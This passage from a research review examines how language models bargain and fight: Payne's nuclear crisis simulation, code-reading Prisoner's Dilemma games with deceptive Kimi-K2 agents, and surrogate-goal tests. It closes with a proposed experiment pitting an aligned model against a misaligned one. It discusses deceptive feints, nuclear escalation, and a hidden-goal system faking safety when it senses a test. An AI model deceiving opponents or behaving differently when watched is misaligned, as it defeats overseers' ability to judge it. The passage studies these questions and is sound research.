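| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
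| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The wins exclude games between copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. The mildest action any of them took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of choices. When a model made a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated in only a quarter of the 268 cases where Payne could observe the response.

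The rules explain some of these seemingly alarming results. Territory decided who won, and whichever side took the more escalatory action generally gained territory from the other. Combat also reduced both sides' forces, by as much as 70% of conventional forces in a single turn of all-out nuclear war, but these losses hurt the winner only by weakening it for later turns. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no division of territory could leave both better off than fighting. The game also couldn't end in an agreed settlement.

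The simulation can't show why parties fight when both could gain from peace, because its scoring removed that gain. A model that refused to concede may have been responding sensibly to the rules, since a concession earned nothing in return and the other side had no way to promise that it would stop there.

The models' announcements also couldn't work as offers, because each model saw its rival's announcement only on the next turn, together with what the rival had done. Announcements could still build a reputation. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust. Fully rational opponents would have learned to discount its announcements, so this looks more like a failure of reasoning than a war caused by private information.

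The simulation did include some private information. If an accident made a model's action more extreme, only that model knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games, and some models considered exploiting their rival's mistaken impression. But measuring how much this hidden information increased fighting would require comparable games without accidents.

### What the models may owe to the prompt

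Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Its median peak escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to between threatening cities and giving a final nuclear warning. It lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

The games with deadlines also differed from the others in the scenarios Payne gave the models. In one, the side controlling more territory after 15 turns would get an entire mining concession, with "no partial victory", so the stake was indivisible as well as subject to a deadline. In another, each model read that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A model that attacked in that game was following its briefing. Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from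 the rest of the scenarios.

The games about rising and declining powers have a similar problem. Payne reports that models in every such game reasoned about windows of opportunity, and he counts this as support for the theory. His example is the phrase "this opportunity may not come again", but Claude attributed this phrase to the scenario. The published rules describe how combat reduces forces but don't explain how a rising power grows. The shift in power was therefore mainly part of the story, and the models may have repeated the story's logic without calculating whether to attack early.

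Human writing about war probably influenced the results too. The two countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and the models had learned from a large literature on that rivalry. The briefing described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini, which sometimes played this leader, presented its unpredictability as a deliberate strategy in 29% of its turns.

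Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another after reading the same material, and each kept its distinctive style whichever country it led, so the prompt didn't determine everything. However, different models could have learned different lessons from the same books, or their developers could have trained them to respond differently to violent scenarios. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

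Payne's comparison of credibility and peace is even weaker. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a war. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pair played only one game, and the two scenarios differed. Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and that newer models may behave differently.

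### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models a better reason to cooperate. Besides testing whether models could predict what a program would do, they had models write programs to play against each other. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperated would each earn 30 points, and two who always defected would each earn 10, so conflict left both worse off.

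Each experiment lasted ten stages. In each stage, two models wrote new programs, which could read each other's code and then played ten rounds. Before writing, each model could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Both players were always Kimi-K2, given one of three instructions: to maximise its own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to use deception where it helped. The researchers ran every pairing of instructions ten times.

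All three types generally did best against the cooperative type. Deceptive agents gained little from deception, and cooperative agents lost only moderately when others exploited them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over and remain dominant, depending on the initial mix.

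They also tested a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Taking a coin of the opponent's colour earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent. In this game, agents that maximised only their own score displaced both other types.

These games test whether readable code can solve a commitment problem, but players who meet repeatedly can also cooperate because they expect retaliation if they don't. The models' programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage, and afterwards responded mainly to the opponent's past behavior. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many settled on versions of tit for tat, which works without seeing any code. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same games with the code hidden.

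A program that loses 3 points in one round can retaliate in the next, but in a war between AIs, one that loses its data centres in a surprise attack may be unable to. Each model could also replace its program at every stage, so its commitments never lasted longer than ten rounds.

Training data is another possible explanation for the cooperation. Tit for tat is one of the best-known strategies in game theory, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that it appears often in training data. The coin game has no equally famous solution, and cooperative agents died out in the simulation of that game. But tit for tat is much easier to program than a strategy for moving around a grid, so the difference may be unrelated to training data.

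Only the deceptive agents regularly used feints, and the researchers had told them to deceive. Their behaviour shows how well a model can follow such an instruction, but it is only weak evidence of how a system with a hidden goal of its own would bargain.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't test whether models' programs could meet formal safety proofs. Duclaux and colleagues have since made progress on a related problem by having AI agents based on Claude write most of a formal version of the theory of programs that read each other. The work took about two months and contains about 159,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The researchers wrote the definitions and the statements to be proved. Nobody had to trust the agents' proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones.

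This could help two AIs that distrust each other, since one could accept a proof written by the other. But the proofs are about programs written in a small language designed for the purpose, and an AI would still have to show that such a program controlled its actions.

### Testing a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested a way to make threats less harmful, not a cause of war. They tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning money, so that a model would respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on hurting its user.

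The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the alternative version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. The researchers normally asked each model 20 times whether to give in. A model that gave in to the rumour threat 12 times, for example, should give in to the money-burning threat about as often.

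The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The third split the task into three separate requests: detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and answer the translation. The fourth used the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

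Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both were much better than the simple prompt. The researchers also tested the models for side effects on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, and on standard tests of ability and alignment. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The model that gives the final answer receives only an ordinary threat, so it can't reason that burning money would do its user no harm. In other situations, the detection step should find no threat to burn money, and the model answers as usual.

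The models' normal responses to threats depended heavily on the prompt. In early trials, some models never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that pointless threats are rare in human writing, where a person who makes a strange threat usually has reason to expect it to work. They added instructions to make the responses more varied and to stop the models from giving in to pointless threats. The experiment therefore shows that a method can copy a pattern of responses, but not that the pattern was a sensible way to bargain.

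Carrying out a threat had no real consequences for anyone, because the companies and their victims existed only in the text. The experiment also had no live opponent, so it couldn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. The three-step method might make a threatener more doubtful, because an owner could remove the translation step without changing the underlying model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in 2024, so newer models might respond differently.

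### A closer test

None of these experiments with language models had an aligned system bargain with a misaligned one over something both valued. The models played characters or followed instructions, and their territory, points and dollars had no value after the game.

Researchers could create small but real stakes by letting two models divide 100 credits. The aligned model would represent volunteers, who would receive money for each credit it won. Researchers would train the other model to pursue a harmless goal that the volunteers don't share, such as extending a catalogue of prime numbers, and each credit it won would buy computing time for this. Before the bargaining, they would check that this model gives up other rewards for computing time. They would also check whether it values 100 credits twice as much as 50, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish a failure to bargain from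 a preference for risk.

They could then change one condition at a time, using the numbers from earlier examples. Except where the table shows different values, the aligned model has a 70% chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs its side 10 credits and its rival 5.

| Version of the game | What changes | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Both know the odds and losses, and software enforces any agreement | Peace, with 60 to 75 credits for the volunteers |
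| Hidden resolve | The rival's loss is between 0 and 20, only the rival knows it, and the aligned model makes one final demand | A demand of 75 and a fight in 25% of games |
| Shifting power | There are 100 credits in each of two periods, one side's odds fall from 80% to 20%, each side loses 10 by fighting, and nothing enforces promises | An immediate attack by the declining side |
| Shifting power with enforcement | As above, but software enforces any agreement | Peace |
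| Indivisible stake | One side must get all 100 credits, and nothing enforces a payment or lottery | A fight |
| Blind commitments | Each model locks in a demand without seeing the other's | Peace or a fight, depending on what each expects |

The baseline is the most important version. If the models often fought in it, none of Fearon's three causes could explain the fighting, and researchers would have to look for mistakes, conflict-prone preferences or habits learned from human texts. They could test for those habits by describing the same game as a war, a business dispute and a set of abstract choices. The payoffs would be identical, so if the models fought more often in the war version, the wording would be the cause.

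Distinguishing a 25% rate of fighting from a 10% rate would take about 100 games per version, assuming the games are independent. Repeated runs of one model may all contain the same mistake, so the researchers would need several models and wordings. They could also simulate a dispute over a much larger prize by reducing the losses from fighting to 1 credit and 0.5 credits.

Further versions could test the remedies. The rival could receive a certificate that proves how much it would lose by fighting, and choose whether to show it. It could also choose between threatening the volunteers' payments and making an equally expensive threat against a surrogate goal. This would add a live opponent, which the existing test lacks. In another version, the aligned model would have to ask the volunteers before accepting an offer, and its rival could attack during the delay.

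Such an experiment would still differ from a real standoff, because the researchers would choose the misaligned model's goal and so would know it. A system that had acquired a hidden goal by accident might recognise the test and accept every reasonable offer to look safe. Researchers could check whether it bargained differently when it seemed to believe nobody was watching, but they couldn't safely give it weapons to find out whether it would use them.
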